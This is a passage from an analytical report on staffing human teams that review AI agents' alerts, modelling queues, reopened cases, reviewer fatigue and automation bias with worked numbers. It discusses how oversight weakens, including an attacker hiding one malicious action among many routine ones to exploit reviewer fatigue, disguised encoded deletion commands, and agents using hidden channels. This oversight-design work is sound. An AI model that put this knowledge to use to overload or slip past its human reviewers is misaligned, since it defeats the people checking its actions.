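| 1% | 300 | 30 hours | 21 |
| 5% | 1,500 | about 6 days | 81 |
| 100% | 30,000 | about 4 months | 1,506 |

A reserve of reviewers can cover the bursts in the first two rows. The last row would require 1,500 reviewers, and nobody will keep that many ready, even though a faulty update could plausibly affect every agent. For bursts of that size, the company needs a way to group the alerts or stop the agents.

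Growth makes the problem worse if the company has counted on economies of scale. With ten times as many agents, the same 0.4% would raise 1,200 alerts. With the 67 seats given by the square-root rule, the team would have only 35 reviews an hour to spare, so the burst would take 34 hours to clear instead of 12. Clearing it in 12 hours would require 80 seats, exactly ten times the original team.

The time a burst arrives also affects how long it takes to clear, which a simulation can test by placing the burst at different hours. With 36 alerts an hour by day and 24 by night, eight seats clear 120 extra alerts in seven and a half hours if the burst comes at the start of the night. If it comes at the start of the day, they take sixteen and a half hours, because they make little progress until evening. Some surges come on known dates, such as holidays, so a company can roster extra people for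 them, which it can't do for a substation fire. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, after which the mayor asked for state standards for major events as well as emergencies.

Scenarios can mislead because somebody has to choose them. A team can prepare thoroughly for a failed server and then face agents that recruit one another. A cautious planner can also justify almost any number of staff by imagining a larger disaster. To make the estimate less arbitrary, the company can work out what share of its agents each past incident affected, then apply that share to its present fleet. If it has had few incidents, it can use published cases from elsewhere, though these are mostly the ones that went badly.

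San Francisco's agencies have asked California's regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in joint exercises with the city. Koopman and Cummings likewise want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. An exercise costs far more than another simulation run, but it can reveal faults that nobody thought to model, such as a hotline that leaves a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

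## Reviews that depend on one another

Reviews can depend on one another even when alerts arrive singly rather than in bursts. The queueing formulas treat each review as a separate job that one person starts, finishes and never returns to. In practice, a reviewer may clear an agent's odd database query, see the same agent delete a log an hour later, and have to go back to the query. Other reviews need a specialist, are handed over unfinished to the next shift, or grow because the agent is still working. Below, a *case* is an alert and all the work it leads to, and a *pass* is one period of review on a case.

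### Cases that reopen

Suppose that after each pass in the running example there is a 20% chance that the case comes back (an invented figure, like the others for this company). The average number of passes per case is then

1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

The company still receives 30 alerts an hour, but its reviewers have to complete 37.5 passes an hour. The offered load rises from 6 to 7.5, and the mean wait per pass rises from about 2 minutes to about 19. The table assumes that handling times are exponentially distributed and that reopened cases rejoin the same queue.

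| Passes that reopen (invented) | Passes per hour | Offered load | Mean wait per pass | Passes that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 | 2.1 minutes | 6.7% |
| 10% | 33.3 | 6.7 | 4.8 minutes | 18% |
| 20% | 37.5 | 7.5 | 19 minutes | 53% |
| 25% | 40 | 8 | no limit | – |

The team can never catch up once the reopening rate reaches 25%, the share of time its reviewers would be idle without reopenings. The limit equals this idle share for any team, so a team that would be at 90% utilisation without reopenings can tolerate only rates below 10%. To start 95% of passes within ten minutes at a 20% reopening rate, the company would need ten seats.

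These figures also depend on a later pass taking as long as the first. If reviewers remember the case and need only 6 minutes, the load is 6.75. If cases reopen because they are hard and take 24 minutes the second time, the load is 9, which is too much for eight seats. A planner should time later passes separately and check whether the log already counts each reopening as a new alert. If it does, the arrival rate already includes later passes, and adding them again would overstate the load.

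*Erlang-R* (Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum, 2014) analyses this kind of queue for emergency wards, where a doctor sees a patient, orders tests and sees the patient again when the results arrive. It also gives an example closer to alert review, in which a radiologist starts to read a mammogram, finds that some of the patient's information is missing, and puts the case on hold until it arrives.

With a constant arrival rate and exponential times, the ordinary Erlang C formula still works if the planner divides the arrival rate by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of a return. The time cases spend away doesn't affect the wait unless the arrival rate changes noticeably while a case is open. With 36 alerts an hour by day and 24 by night, a 20% reopening rate produces a load of 9 by day and 6 by night if cases come back at once. If they come back exactly 12 hours later, the day's reopened cases return at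 night and the loads are 8.5 and 6.5. A detailed simulation modeled an Israeli emergency ward where patients saw a doctor between 2.6 and 4.4 times on average. Staffing that allowed for the timing of returns kept the chance of waiting much steadier through the day than staffing based on Erlang C.

Cases on hold can cause a further problem if the team limits how many may be open at once. If reopened cases in the example stay away for four hours on average, about 30 are on hold at any time, and roughly 20 more are under review or waiting. A limit of 40 would keep new alerts out even when a reviewer was free. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) shows that under such a limit, planners have to model returns explicitly even if the arrival rate is constant. However, the limit protects complicated cases that come back many times from competing with an unlimited number of new ones.

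A review can also reopen other people's cases. Suppose one pass in 100 uncovers something, such as a hidden channel between agents, that forces the team to re-read 20 old cases. Each pass still creates an average of 0.2 extra passes, and the average load is still 7.5, but the extra work now arrives in four-hour batches, so waits are longer than the table shows.

The reopening rate may depend on the length of the queue. If reviewers hurry when alerts pile up and make more mistakes, more cases return and the queue grows further. Enos and Herber found such a loop when they added feedback from management pressure and errors to their simulation of an IT team. A third more work items went back to a queue unfinished. High-priority work took 18% longer and medium-priority work 125% longer, and the team completed 75% fewer low-priority items. The low-priority backlog was already growing before they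 added the feedback, so this team had less room to absorb it than a well-staffed one would. Even so, the number of times each case returns to a queue is an easy early warning to track, since most ticketing software can count it.

### Steps that have to happen in order

Some cases, like the weekly audit, consist of several steps, some of which can't start until others finish. A *precedence graph* shows these dependencies as arrows between steps. Suppose a reviewer reads a transcript (12 minutes) and then writes to the person who started the agent (5 minutes), who takes an hour to reply. Meanwhile, a specialist checks the server logs (10 minutes). The decision requires both the person's reply and the specialist's findings, and takes 15 minutes. A second reviewer then takes 10 minutes to sign off.

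The case contains 52 minutes of work, but the longest chain through the graph takes 12 + 5 + 60 + 15 + 10 = 102 minutes, which adding reviewers can't reduce. OpenAI gives a paged team 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false positive. That time would run out long before the reply came, so a case like this would normally lead to the pause, and the staffing level hardly affects that.

The order in which cases are handled can matter, as well as the order within each case, as in the San Francisco blackout. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam could require freeing certain cars first, or several together, which is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. He also suggests that poor methods of sorting, queueing and reassigning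 requests could have made delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He calls these explanations speculation, and Waymo has not published the order in which its agents answered requests.

Suppose ten cars stand in a single lane, each needs one minute of an agent's time, and no car can leave before those ahead of it. If one agent answers from front to back, the cars leave after 5.5 minutes on average. In random order the average is 8.8 minutes, and from back to front all the cars leave after ten minutes. The agent's total work and the average wait for an answer are the same in all three cases, so a company that measured only response times would see no difference between them.

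The same can happen with coding agents. If forty agents are waiting for a change that one agent has asked permission to make, reviewers should handle that request first, even though its risk score wouldn't put it first.

### Reviews that need two people at once

Suppose one alert in eight, or 3.75 an hour, needs a 12-minute conversation between the reviewer and the only specialist on duty, who is not one of the eight reviewers. These conversations keep the specialist busy 75% of the time. If requests come at random, reviewers wait an average of 36 minutes to speak to her, by the single-reviewer formula.

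If reviewers sit idle until the specialist is free, each of these alerts takes 48 extra minutes of a reviewer's time, which raises the offered load by 3, to 9. If they take other alerts in the meantime, the load is only 6.75. But when the specialist becomes free, the reviewer is probably busy with something else, and she would wait about ten minutes on average for him to finish. Each conversation would then take 22 minutes of her time, and she can't fit 3.75 of those into an hour. So one of them has to interrupt the other's work, or they have to exchange written notes instead of talking.

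A simulation can model a joint step by starting it only when both people are free. A formula that adds 12 minutes to the handling time includes the work but not the waiting, which takes longer.

### Reviewers who disagree

Having two people review each alert separately is easier to schedule than having them discuss it. However, it doubles the load, and somebody else has to settle any disagreement.

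Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, measured such disagreement at an Indonesian telecommunications company. They mainly studied software that ranks security alerts, but they also tested it with four of the company's analysts, who marked old alerts as "escalate", "dismiss" or "needs more info" without seeing the software's scores or the original verdicts. Three of the analysts received the same 2,000 alerts, about half of which were real threats according to the original verdicts. The last column of the table assumes that everyone on the first tier judges like one analyst, that 30 alerts arrive each hour, and that each escalated alert takes a second-tier specialist 30 minutes.

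| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Escalations that were real threats | Threats escalated | Second-tier load (invented times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62.2% | 80% | 99.9% | 9.3 |
| Second | 17.2% | 14% | 5% | 2.6 |
| Third | 24.2% | 51% | 25% | 3.6 |

The same alerts could therefore keep either three or nine specialists busy, depending on who reviewed them first. If the company planned for the average of the three analysts, it would expect to keep 5.2 specialists busy and might provide seven second-tier seats. If every first-tier reviewer then judged like the first analyst, the second tier's backlog would grow by almost five cases an hour. A mixed shift would usually come closer to the average, but if its eight reviewers were drawn at random from these three types, about one shift in twenty would still send the seven specialists more cases than they could handle.

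A manager who looked only at the second tier's workload would prefer the second analyst, who missed 95% of the threats.

The analysts also chose different alerts. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was −0.021, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. At that level, two of these analysts would disagree on about half of all alerts. If the company in the running example had two people review every alert and a third settle each disagreement, it would need 2.5 reviews per alert, and its load would rise from 6 to about 15.

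Careful reviewers would probably agree more than this. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, which leaves less than a second and a half per alert, so the analysts must have marked many alerts in bulk. The second analyst did much worse than random choice, which suggests a different idea of what to escalate more than it suggests carelessness. The verdicts that defined a real threat had themselves come from the company's analysts. Two analysts agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.588, on a smaller set that the software had ranked as most suspicious. Even there, one escalated 14.3% of the alerts and the other 6.1%, so the second tier would have more than twice as much work with one analyst on duty as with the other.

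### Interruptions

The simulated policy of letting alerts interrupt planned work assumed that people lose no time when they switch. The best-known field evidence against that assumption is *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), which followed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at an outsourcing company for more than 700 hours and timed each activity to the second. People worked on one project for an average of 11 minutes before they switched or were interrupted, slightly less time than an alert review takes in the running example. Interruptions ended 57% of these stretches. People resumed most of the interrupted work on the same day, but only after more than two other activities.

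One worker said that after an interruption he forgot what he had been testing and sometimes ran the same test again. Others did something else until they remembered where they had left off. Interruptions about the same project bothered the workers much less, and one manager found them useful. This is a good reason to send a new alert about an agent to whoever is already reviewing that agent.

The study measured how often work was interrupted and what people did before returning to it, but not how many minutes they lost in resuming it. Laboratory experiments have measured the time people take to resume a task, with mixed results. A few seconds' warning before an interruption helps people resume faster, while in some simple tasks interruptions did no harm or even improved performance. None of these tasks resembles reading an agent's transcript, so an oversight team has to measure how much time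 its own reviewers lose to interruptions.

If 57% of the reviews in the running example are interrupted and each interruption adds two minutes of re-reading, the mean wait rises from 2.1 to 4.6 minutes. With five minutes of re-reading it reaches 20 minutes, and with seven the team has no spare capacity.

The lost time also affects whether alerts should interrupt planned work. In the earlier example, up to 19 alerts an hour pulled reviewers away from audits and reports, which needed 12.8 of the 16 hours available each shift. If each interruption loses two minutes, reviewers lose five of those 16 hours and the planned work no longer fits. Even 75 seconds per interruption would use up the margin. Finishing the current piece of work before turning to an alert looked slightly worse in that example, but it may well be better in practice.

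### Handovers between shifts

An average of six reviews are in progress at each shift change. If the outgoing reviewers stay to finish, they work 12 minutes of overtime on average. If they hand the cases over and each successor spends 6 minutes re-reading, the three daily shift changes take less than two hours of reviewer time in total, which is negligible for a team that supplies 192 hours a day.

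Longer cases are more of a problem. If 30 cases are on hold and each needs a five-minute briefing at each of three daily shift changes, handovers take seven and a half hours a day, nearly a third of a seat. A two-day investigation also passes through six handovers. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has a 26% chance of being lost by the end. The lost detail may be the one that connected two alerts, and queue statistics would not show the resulting error.

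A team can let investigators keep their own cases across shifts, which avoids the briefings but leaves each case untouched for 16 hours a day. That is acceptable if someone has paused the agent. If the agent is still running, the case should probably go to an investigator on the next shift, and an hour of overlap, like the one in Waymo's shifts, gives people time to explain it.

### Agents that keep working while the case is open

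When an agent carries on during the wait, the reviewer has more to read at the end of it. At the 45 decisions an hour estimated for Anthropic's agents, ten minutes of waiting adds seven or eight decisions to the record. Suppose that reading them takes one extra minute:

handling time = 12 minutes + 0.1 × wait

On a normal day this hardly matters, because a two-minute wait adds only 12 seconds to a review. But after a 40-minute wait, a review takes 16 minutes, and eight people can complete 30 an hour, which is exactly the rate at which alerts arrive. Beyond that point reviewers fall behind, so waits grow longer, which makes the reviews longer still. The burst of 120 alerts would push waits to three hours, well past that point. The team recovered within 12 hours in the simpler calculation, but here it would never recover unless somebody intervened.

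Averages from ordinary weeks would not reveal this threshold, because waits in those weeks stay far below 40 minutes. A planner can look for it by plotting handling time against waiting time in the logs. Pausing each agent when its alert arrives removes the effect, because the record stops growing. If that would disrupt too much work, the company can pause agents only once waits pass a limit, such as 20 minutes.

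### Oversight work that raises no alert

Staffing models start when an alert arrives, but people who oversee agents do much of their work earlier. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised the coding agents they used. They found four kinds of work:

- **Control in advance:** developers write standing instructions and list actions that the agent may never take.
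- **Planning with the agent:** they agree on a design and split the task into small pieces that they can test separately.
- **Monitoring during the run:** they watch the agent's actions or its written reasoning and stop it if it goes astray.
- **Review afterwards:** they read and test the result and ask for corrections.

Hardly any developers monitored agents as they ran, partly because the tasks were small. They talked most about reviewing the code afterwards. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again. In queueing terms, this is a reopened case whose later passes are no shorter than the first. If 40% of versions needed another correction, a 12-minute review would become an average of 20 minutes of work per task. Thirty tasks an hour would then create an offered load of 10, so the team would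 need at least eleven reviewers to keep up.

The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or accepted code because it passed its tests. Others skimmed, or trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. A log would record these as quick, successful reviews. A planner who bases staffing on handling times from such a log will provide too few people to review the work without shortcuts.

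A model that covers only reviews also leaves out the reviews that earlier work prevents. If the company moved one of its eight reviewers to writing better instructions for the agents, the remaining seven would keep the late share about the same as long as alerts fell by a sixth, from 30 an hour to 25. The interviews don't show whether better instructions would reduce alerts that much. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 were checking their own agents, not handling other people's alerts as a team. The study is good evidence that these kinds of work exist, but it gives no basis for estimating how many hours they take.

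### When independence is a fair approximation

The simple formulas still suit checks that are short, self-contained and reversible. A short check leaves little time for interruptions or for the agent to change the situation. If the request contains everything the reviewer needs, nobody has to wait for a specialist or a reply. And if a wrong decision is easy to undo, correcting it is another small job. A request to install a well-known software package in a test environment and a request from a single robotaxi about a parked van on an ordinary evening both meet all three conditions.

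A few reviews that depend on one another have little effect on waits. If 3% of passes reopen in the running example, the mean wait rises from 2.1 to 2.7 minutes, and that increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. A company can check its logs for the share of cases that reopen, the share that more than one person handles, and whether reviews take longer after long waits. If all three effects are small, Erlang C is good enough.

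The company should measure these shares by working time as well as by number of alerts. In the earlier example of uneven reviews, 90% of alerts took 6 minutes each and 10% took 66. If all the short reviews were independent and all the long ones depended on one another, the formula would describe 90% of the alerts but only 45% of the team's work.

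## How workload changes the quality of review

The queueing formulas and simulations so far count a review as finished when the reviewer closes the alert. They don't record whether the decision was right, so a team that speeds up by checking less looks better on every measure they produce.

Suppose alerts in the running example rise from 30 to 36 an hour, and the eight reviewers respond by cutting each review from 12 minutes to 10. The offered load stays at 6, the mean wait falls from 2.1 to 1.8 minutes, and only 4.8% of reviews begin more than ten minutes late. The team now meets the target it narrowly missed before, while handling a fifth more alerts. Suppose also that one alert in 300 is dangerous, that a 12-minute review catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and that a 10-minute review catches 80% (all invented figures). Reviewers then miss about four dangerous alerts a week, up from fewer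 than two, but the queue statistics don't measure missed alerts.

Reviewers miss dangers because they are rushed, but also because they seldom see one, because they trust the monitor's label, or because a quiet shift has dulled their attention. Adding staff reduces the rush, but it doesn't address the rarity of dangers or misplaced trust in the label, and on a quiet shift it leaves each person with even less to do.

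### Working faster when the queue is long

Much of the field evidence on rushed work comes from hospitals. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) studied two very different jobs at an American teaching hospital, one of which was moving patients between departments. They had records of about 17,000 trips, which averaged 13 minutes, and measured load as the share of transporters who were busy. After adjusting for the route, the equipment and the individual worker, they found that a 20% rise in load made trips about 3% faster.

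A 3 per cent reduction in review time has a large effect on a team near full capacity. In the running example, with 36 alerts an hour and 12-minute reviews, it would cut the mean wait from 10.5 minutes to 7.2.

The transporters could not keep up the faster pace. When load stayed 0.1 above its usual level for four hours, trips became about 0.9% slower. If the same held for the eight reviewers, four hours at 90% utilisation instead of 75% would cancel almost half of the speed-up. The hospital kept no record of transporters' mistakes, such as taking a patient to the wrong place, so Kc and Terwiesch could not tell whether transporters made more mistakes on faster trips. Many alert teams will also have no record of their reviewers' mistakes.

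The other job was heart and chest surgery, where the data covered the outcomes of 2,740 patients. The average stay was 13 days, and patients went home more than two days sooner when the unit was 10% fuller. This estimate adjusts for recent overload, and without that adjustment the effect is little more than a quarter as large.

Sustained overload in the week before a patient's admission significantly raised deaths in the hospital, but how full the unit was during the stay had no significant effect. By the study's formula, overload of 0.1 added about 2.2 percentage points to a death rate that averaged 6.8%, with a plausible range from about half a point to four points. Early discharge had a much smaller effect. Each day sooner raised the odds of death in the following 30 days by 14%, from a baseline below 1%.

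For an alert team, this suggests that a busy week harms review quality more than a busy hour does, which a dashboard of hourly wait times would not show. But the evidence is observational, and a surgical unit differs from a review team in almost every other way.

Speeding up also has a limit. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* describes an N-shaped relation between a hospital's occupancy and its patients' length of stay. As occupancy rises, stays lengthen, then shorten as staff hurry, then lengthen again once staff can no longer compensate by working harder. A simulation that lets reviewers speed up without limit will therefore underestimate the backlog after a large burst of alerts.

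### Checking less when others are waiting

Cutting a review short can be sensible. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) analyses a mathematical model in which someone runs a series of imperfect tests on a customer while others wait. After each test, she updates her belief about the customer's type. She keeps testing while that belief lies within a certain interval and decides once it falls outside. Under the best strategy, the interval shrinks as congestion grows, because each extra test delays everyone else.

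A heavy workload can make review much less accurate. Suppose one in ten alerts of a certain type is dangerous, and the reviewer can run a series of checks, each of which takes four minutes and gives the right answer 80% of the time (invented figures). Each result multiplies or divides the odds of danger by four. One clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 2.7%, and a second lowers it to 0.7%.

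On a quiet day, she clears an alert when she puts the chance that it is dangerous below 1% and escalates it when she puts that chance above 50%. She runs an average of 2.9 checks in just under 12 minutes and wrongly clears 6% of the dangerous alerts. When the queue is long, she clears anything below 5%, so one clean result at the start is enough. The average falls to 1.5 checks, or 6 minutes, but she now wrongly clears 24% of the dangerous alerts. A planner who saw only the handling times would conclude that the team's capacity had doubled.

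In the model of Alizamir and colleagues, the best decision under congestion can contradict the test results. That makes sense when a wrong diagnosis does little more harm than a delay. If a missed alert could lead to irreversible harm, the organisation should set a minimum depth of review and accept a longer queue. Reviewers can't make this trade-off well unless someone tells them how bad a miss is compared with a delay.

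People also make this trade-off badly in the laboratory. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested a model of this kind and found that participants stopped testing too early when congestion was low and gathering more information had little downside, and too late when congestion was high. This led to less accurate diagnoses and more congestion than the best strategy would have produced. A manager who adds reviewers therefore can't assume that the team will use the free time to check more carefully.

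Errors can rise with congestion, even though the experiment might suggest that busy reviewers are too thorough. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) used data from more than 350,000 visits to an emergency department, where doctors decide whether to admit patients or send them home, much as reviewers decide whether to escalate an alert or dismiss it. The doctors made more errors when the department was congested.

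### When dangerous alerts are rare

If one alert in 300 is dangerous, the company gets about 17 dangerous alerts among the 5,040 each week, and each of its 45 reviewers sees one every two to three weeks on average. Breast screening has a similar rate. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when both are equally easy to see. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this *prevalence effect* with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. If the same held for the 17 dangerous alerts each week, reviewers would miss about five instead of one.

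Experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and in American airport security officers.

According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. They also answer "nothing there" sooner, look at fewer objects in each image, and raise fewer false alarms. In an alert team, these changes would shorten the queue and send fewer cases to specialists, so the decline in quality would look like an improvement.

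Giving people more time may not help them find rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce missed targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and feedback worked, and this also increased false alarms. Other researchers have added known test cases to the work, which in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* did no better than screening each image twice.

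These experiments mostly used images, whereas a reviewer reading an agent's transcript works through text in order, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The effect depends on the share of alerts that are dangerous, not on their number, so adding a ninth seat would shorten the queue but leave dangerous alerts just as rare.

### Following the monitor's label

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's judgement without checking it properly. A person may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or act on a wrong recommendation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of this tendency.

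In an alert queue, the bias becomes a problem when the monitor attaches a verdict to each alert. Suppose it labels almost all harmless alerts "probably harmless", but also gives this label to one dangerous alert in five. A reviewer who reads every alert closely misses 10% of the dangerous ones, whatever the label. If she accepts 60% of the "probably harmless" labels without reading the alerts, she misses 21%. She also finishes in well under half the time, which makes the shortcut tempting when alerts pile up. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took similar shortcuts with their own agents, though they faced no queue.

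All the extra misses occur on alerts the monitor got wrong. A second reviewer who sees the same label will probably make many of the same mistakes, so double review offers less protection than it appears to. Hiding the label until the reviewer has recorded her own verdict would make the two judgements more independent, but the company would lose the time the label was supposed to save.

The 60% in this example is invented. A company could roughly estimate its own figure from the review times in its logs. If reviewers spend seconds on alerts with a reassuring label and 12 minutes on similar alerts without one, they are probably not reading the labeled alerts.

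### Too little to do, and too much

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In classic vigilance experiments, people watch for signals that soon disappear, whereas an alert stays in the queue until somebody opens it. Loss of vigilance therefore matters less for a reviewer with a steady stream of alerts than for someone who watches agents live or waits through the night for an urgent page. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) stresses the need to consider the whole range of air traffic controllers' workload, from low levels to the overload that planners naturally worry about.

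Some operator simulations treat both very low and very high workloads as risky. In *A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance*, Nneji and Cummings (2024) describe a simulation of railway dispatchers that they built for the US rail regulator. It records each dispatcher's utilisation hour by hour, because performance is more likely to suffer below 30% and above 70%. They take these limits from earlier research, mostly on people who supervise automated vehicles, though their citations go back to a 1908 experiment on mice.

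By this standard, the eight seats in the running example are too busy at 75%. A ninth would lower utilisation to 67%. The lower limit matters for a company that staffs permanently for bursts. The 15 seats needed to match its on-call reserve would be busy 40% of the time on average, and 32% when alerts fall to 24 an hour at night. Planned work could fill some of the idle time. The lower limit is less certain than the upper one, since people with few required tasks often find others to do.

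The experimental support is clearest for the upper limit. In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010), 74 participants supervised a simulated team of different types of unmanned vehicles. Busier operators were slower to attend to vehicles that needed them. Adding this delay to the researchers' discrete-event simulation made it reproduce the experiment more accurately and better predict results for other combinations of vehicles.

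A similar delay in the running example would count as working time, because the reviewer handles nothing else until they notice the next alert. If the delay were one minute per alert, the offered load would rise to 6.5 and the mean wait would double to 4.2 minutes.

### The tiring reviewer in "Oversight Has a Capacity"

A busy team can reduce its load by reviewing fewer cases, but any dangerous ones it skips will go through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this choice for coding agents. Software called a *guard* checks each action an agent proposes and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

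The reviewer becomes less reliable as the number of reviews grows. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action on review number *n* is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review until the 65th, and stays at 20% from then on.

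Turan tested thresholds on 125 hand-labelled actions: 42 that were safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that should be blocked. The set was deliberately difficult, with 54 ambiguous actions, such as deploying code to a test server, and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. Rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. In the table, "dangerous" means the 83 actions that needed approval or blocking.

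| Reviewer capacity | Share sent to a person at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if a person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to a person is less safe than sending 64% or 72% of them. With partial review, the guard wrongly allows some dangerous actions, but the reviewer is less tired and catches more of those they review. The remaining actions include too few dangerous ones to justify the extra attention needed to review them.

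Part of the effect may come from the order of the actions. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, then by the formula 52% of them would get through under full review at a capacity of 25, not 57%. They probably came somewhat late in the sequence, when the simulated reviewer was most tired. An even spread would change the percentages but probably not the general pattern.

An attacker can exploit the same fatigue. In a second simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among many routine ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a person, the attack has a 40% chance of success with 50 routine actions. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs more routine actions but can still succeed. The attack always fails with fewer than about 100, but has an 80% chance of success with about 250.

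Turan says that the main result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. No human reviewers took part. Turan estimated how much reviewers disagree by having language models play three personas, which agreed only moderately. One person labeled the data, and every experiment uses the same 125 actions. Two-thirds of these are dangerous, whereas dangerous actions are probably rare in most real streams. The formula also ignores how quickly reviews are done, so it treats 45 reviews in an hour as no more tiring than 45 in a day and doesn't let reviewers recover during breaks.

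The formula can still illustrate how misses might grow in the running example. Thirty alerts an hour, shared among eight people over an eight-hour shift, come to 30 reviews each. If each reviewer has a capacity of 25, their reliability on the last review is 0.9. Their average reliability over the shift is 0.99, so the team would miss 1% of dangerous alerts, or about one every six weeks.

At 45 alerts an hour, each reviewer would handle 45 in a shift. Reliability on the last one falls to 0.6, and the team misses 9% of dangerous alerts, more than two a week. A 50% increase in alerts therefore leads to about 14 times as many misses. This calculation understates the misses because it ignores the effect of hurrying, and 45 reviews in eight hours leave less than 11 minutes for each. Under the same formula, four-hour shifts would eliminate all misses. That is implausible, and a company should not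 redesign its shifts around an assumed curve.

### Reporting missed dangers beside waits

A discrete-event simulation needs only a few more lines to include errors. It already knows how many alerts are waiting when a review starts and how many reviews each person has done. The planner adds one function for how reviewers speed up under a backlog and another for how much they catch at a given speed:

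```
when a review starts:
    n = this reviewer's reviews so far this shift, including this one
    speed = effect of the current backlog on review time
    handling time = random draw x speed
when it finishes:
    chance of catching a danger = depth(speed) x r(n)
    add (1 - that chance) / 300 to the missed-danger total
    if the alert waited 10 minutes or less:
        add that chance / 300 to the caught-in-time total
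```

Dividing by 300 treats every alert as equally likely to be dangerous. The program could instead mark one alert in 300 as dangerous at random and randomly decide whether the reviewer catches it, but the results would be noisy. A team that misses about two dangerous alerts a week would miss about 95 in a simulated year, and chance alone would move that figure by up to 20% either way. If some types of alert are more dangerous than others, each type needs its own probability.

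The next table applies this to four versions of the running example. It uses Turan's formula with a capacity of 25 and the invented catch rates of 90% for a 12-minute review and 80% for a 10-minute one. For simplicity, we assume that the average review time doesn't change with the backlog and that every reviewer handles the same number of alerts.

| Team (invented figures) | Mean wait | Reviews that start late | Dangerous alerts missed per week | Dangers caught after a wait of 10 minutes or less |
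|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 alerts an hour, 8 seats, 12-minute reviews | 2.1 minutes | 6.7% | 1.8 of 17 | 83% |
| 36 alerts an hour, 8 seats, 12-minute reviews | 10.5 minutes | 36% | 2.7 of 20 | 55% |
| 36 alerts an hour, 8 seats, 10-minute reviews | 1.8 minutes | 4.8% | 4.6 of 20 | 73% |
| 36 alerts an hour, 9 seats, 12-minute reviews | 2.9 minutes | 9.6% | 2.3 of 20 | 80% |

Only the hurried team meets the target of responding to 95% of alerts within ten minutes, but it also misses more dangerous alerts than any other option, twice as many as nine people who take their time. A company that judged the options by the response target alone would choose this team.

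With only eight seats, full-length reviews are better if the agents stop while they wait for review. If the agents carry on, hurried reviews are probably better, because they catch 73% of dangers after a short wait, compared with 55% for full-length reviews.

Nneji and Cummings model further effects that would be useful in modeling an alert team. In their model, dispatchers take 1% longer on each task with every hour, so a 12-minute review would take about 13 minutes by the end of an eight-hour shift. Each type of task has its own probability of human error, and dispatchers who coordinate closely are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. Tasks can also expire before anyone completes them, and the results include failed tasks as well as workload and time.

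The error rates will usually be the least certain inputs, so the planner should vary them and see whether the decision changes. With 36 alerts an hour, the hurried team catches more dangers in time than the unhurried team of eight if its 10-minute reviews catch at least 61% of dangers. To match an unhurried team of nine, those reviews would have to catch 87%. The company may not know the true catch rate, but it could be fairly confident that the rate is above 61% and much less confident that it is above 87%.

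## Adjusting the alert stream to the team

If the company in the running example can't fill a ninth seat and doesn't want hurried reviews, it can send its eight reviewers fewer alerts, match alerts to reviewers more carefully, automate part of the review work, or slow down the agents. Most of these options shorten the queue by giving up some oversight or some of the agents' work, and the queue statistics don't measure either loss.

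### Raising the escalation threshold

The *escalation threshold* is the risk score above which the monitor sends a case to a person. Suppose alerts have grown to 36 an hour, about 20 a week are dangerous, and the threshold is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A 12-minute review catches 90% of the dangerous alerts that reach a reviewer. The table shows what happens if the company raises the threshold, not counting the effects of fatigue.

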